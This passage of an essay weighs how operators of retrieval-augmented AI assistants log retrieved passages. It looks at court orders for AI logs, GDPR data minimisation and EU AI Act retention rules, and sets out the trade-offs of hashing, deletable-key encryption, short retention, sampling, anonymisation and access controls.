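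These orders do not establish that a court has obtained retrieved passages. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the logs as conversations that include prompts and outputs. But the publishers' accusations, according to Willison, cover articles reproduced through RAG as well as from training data. A log of prompts and outputs can show that an answer copied an article, but not whether the model was given the article or learned it in training. A context record would help distinguish these cases.

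Two lawsuits against Perplexity, whose answer engine uses RAG on web content, come closer. In a letter to the court, Perplexity (2025) described the publisher Dow Jones's claims as being about copying news into the engine's index and producing infringing answers. ACEDS's *The AI Company Is the Evidence* reports that the publishers Britannica and Merriam-Webster make similar claims in a separate case. Moreno (2026) reports in *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs* that a judge ordered Perplexity in April 2026 to give Dow Jones seven more months of internal user-activity logs and rejected its objection that this was too burdensome. That description of the logs does not mention retrieved text either.

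The two kinds of claim need different records. A dated list of the index's contents could prove that a company had copied an article into the index. The publisher would need a context record to connect the article to a particular answer. Without one, it would have to rely mainly on similarities in wording. A context record could also help the company's defence by proving that the model did not receive the article.

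Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that every log of a model's use is potential evidence in court. The warning is sound, although courts do refuse some requests. In September 2025, the court in the OpenAI litigation declined to make The New York Times hand over prompts and outputs from its own internal AI tool. According to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025), the court found these records irrelevant to the main copyright questions. It added that reviewing tens of thousands of entries for privileged material would be disproportionate.

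### The case against keeping everything

Suppose an acting team leader asks the staff assistant how to arrange cover for an absent colleague, and the search returns a manager's note about the colleague's illness. A context record that stores text copies the note into the log. When the temporary role ends, the team leader loses access to the note, but anyone who can read the log can still read the copy. If the company later deletes the note at the colleague's request, the copy remains in the log until somebody finds and deletes it.

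Finding every copy of a person's data is difficult. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that erasure has to cover the document, its chunks and vectors, any cached answer that cites it, and any summary based on it. This requires a map from each person to the chunks about them, which most deployments do not have. A log that stores full text adds another copy of a chunk each time a question retrieves it. Ding and colleagues warn of the same problem in agents with lasting memory, where a deleted record can survive in material that software derived from it.

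The log also makes a breach worse. At 1,000 questions a day and five passages per question, it would hold about 900,000 copies of passages after six months. An intruder with the hotel employee's password could reach at most 31,000 of the 40,000 chunks. An intruder with the log could read any chunk that anyone's question had retrieved, including some of the 9,000 hidden from that employee. The log would also reveal who had asked what. A question about leave for chemotherapy is sensitive even if the retrieved passage is a general rule.

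Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation. The AI Act states that it does not affect the GDPR. Because the company's staff assistant is not high-risk, the Act gives the company no reason to log everything the assistant retrieves. Even for a high-risk system, Articles 19 and 26 allow data-protection law to change the six-month minimum. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls that minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The minimum helps justify keeping logs for six months, but an operator needs a separate reason to keep them longer.

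Most of the records will never help anyone. If one answer in 10,000 leads to a dispute, the other 9,999 records expose people's data without benefiting them. The operator cannot predict which answer someone will dispute, but almost any data might be useful one day, and if that were reason enough to keep it, data minimisation would have no effect.

An operator cannot be sure of deleting the records on schedule either. A court can suspend deletion, as one did in OpenAI's case. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, can require their operators to keep all the data it considers necessary to assess compliance. People who used a service because it promised to delete their chats after 30 days may then find that it has kept them.

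### What each safeguard gives up

These objections are reasons not to store everything in readable form indefinitely. They are weaker against more limited records, but nearly every limit also removes some evidence.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | Evidence it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| References and hashes instead of text | Extra copies of personal text | The wording, once the source text is gone |
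| Encryption with deletable keys | Theft of the log; copies left in backups | The wording, once the operator deletes the key |
| Short retention | Amount of text exposed at any time | Everything about answers disputed later |
| Sampling | Number of records | Most individual disputes |
| Removing names before storage | Identification of people in the log | Exact wording, and whose data the model received |
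| Separate access rights | Misuse by staff | None, if an independent auditor has access |

Darapaneni and colleagues favour storing hashes and the identifiers of retrieved chunks, since the collection already holds the text. For the hotel question, this works as long as the company archives its old policies, but it would lose the wording of a summary written for a single call. Darapaneni and colleagues would also let operators keep hashes after an erasure request. The hash of the note about the colleague's illness would need an added secret value to stop anyone from working out the note by guessing. If the operator destroys that value to complete the erasure, nobody can use the hash to check a surviving copy.

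With deletable keys, the operator encrypts each distinct passage under its own key and stores the keys separately from the log. Deleting one key makes every copy of that passage unreadable, including copies in backups, provided no copy of the key survives. If the hash chain covers the encrypted entries, deleting a key leaves the chain intact, whereas removing an entry would break it. An auditor could then confirm that a record existed and that nobody had altered it, but could not read the passage.

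The keys have to be assigned to passages rather than to the people who ask questions, because the colleague in the manager's note never used the assistant. The company still needs the map from people to passages to know which key to delete. Until it deletes the key, a court can order it to decrypt the text. Whether text without a key counts as erased is a question for data-protection law.

A record kept only briefly may be gone by the time someone complains. If the company deleted text after 30 days, it would delete the record of the 14 October answer on 13 November. An employee who travelled in late November and claimed expenses in December would have no record to support the claim. If the automatic logs of a high-risk system included the text, a 30-day limit would also fall short of the six-month minimum.

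Darapaneni and colleagues propose keeping different parts of the record for different periods. The operator would keep identifiers and other structure for as long as the law requires. It would keep content only if the system had blocked the answer or sent it for review, or if the answer had become a "record", meaning that someone had stored it outside the session, sent it on or relied on it. The idea is sensible, but the storage condition covers almost every answer in their example, because it keeps conversation history for 30 days. The reliance condition depends on facts the software may not have. If the employee books the hotel by phone, the assistant has no data showing that anyone used its answer.

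Sampling works better for questions about the system than for questions about one answer. If the company keeps a random 100 of its 10,000 records, a fault that affects 2% of answers has an 87% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, but the employee with the hotel complaint has only a 1% chance of finding the relevant record. A sample of 20 million logs may be enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, but it cannot be used to establish what happened in a conversation outside the sample.

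An operator can also use a rule to choose which records to keep. Article 12(3) requires logging the camera image only if the search led to a match, so images of passers-by who matched nobody need not be logged. But a log with only the matched images would not help anyone investigate why the system missed a wanted person.

Removing names can leave other clues to a person's identity. In the sick-leave example, a job title and a date might be enough to identify the colleague. Anderson Kill says it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removes identifying details. Removing those details would also prevent an auditor from checking whether the assistant had retrieved the right person's file.

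Limiting who can read the record loses the least evidence. In Darapaneni and colleagues' insurance example, a claims officer can read her own records, an auditor can read all of them, and engineers receive only operational data. The system also logs who reads a record. But these limits don't reduce the amount of text that an intruder could read after getting past the controls, or that a court could order disclosed.

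For the staff assistant, the company could keep references for a year and encrypted text until the deadline for expense claims has passed. If someone disputed an answer, the company would suspend deletion of the record of that answer, its keys and the archived documents it refers to. The bank has a harder choice, because a mortgage may prove unsuitable years after the advice, and the records that could explain the advice may also contain details of the customer's income.
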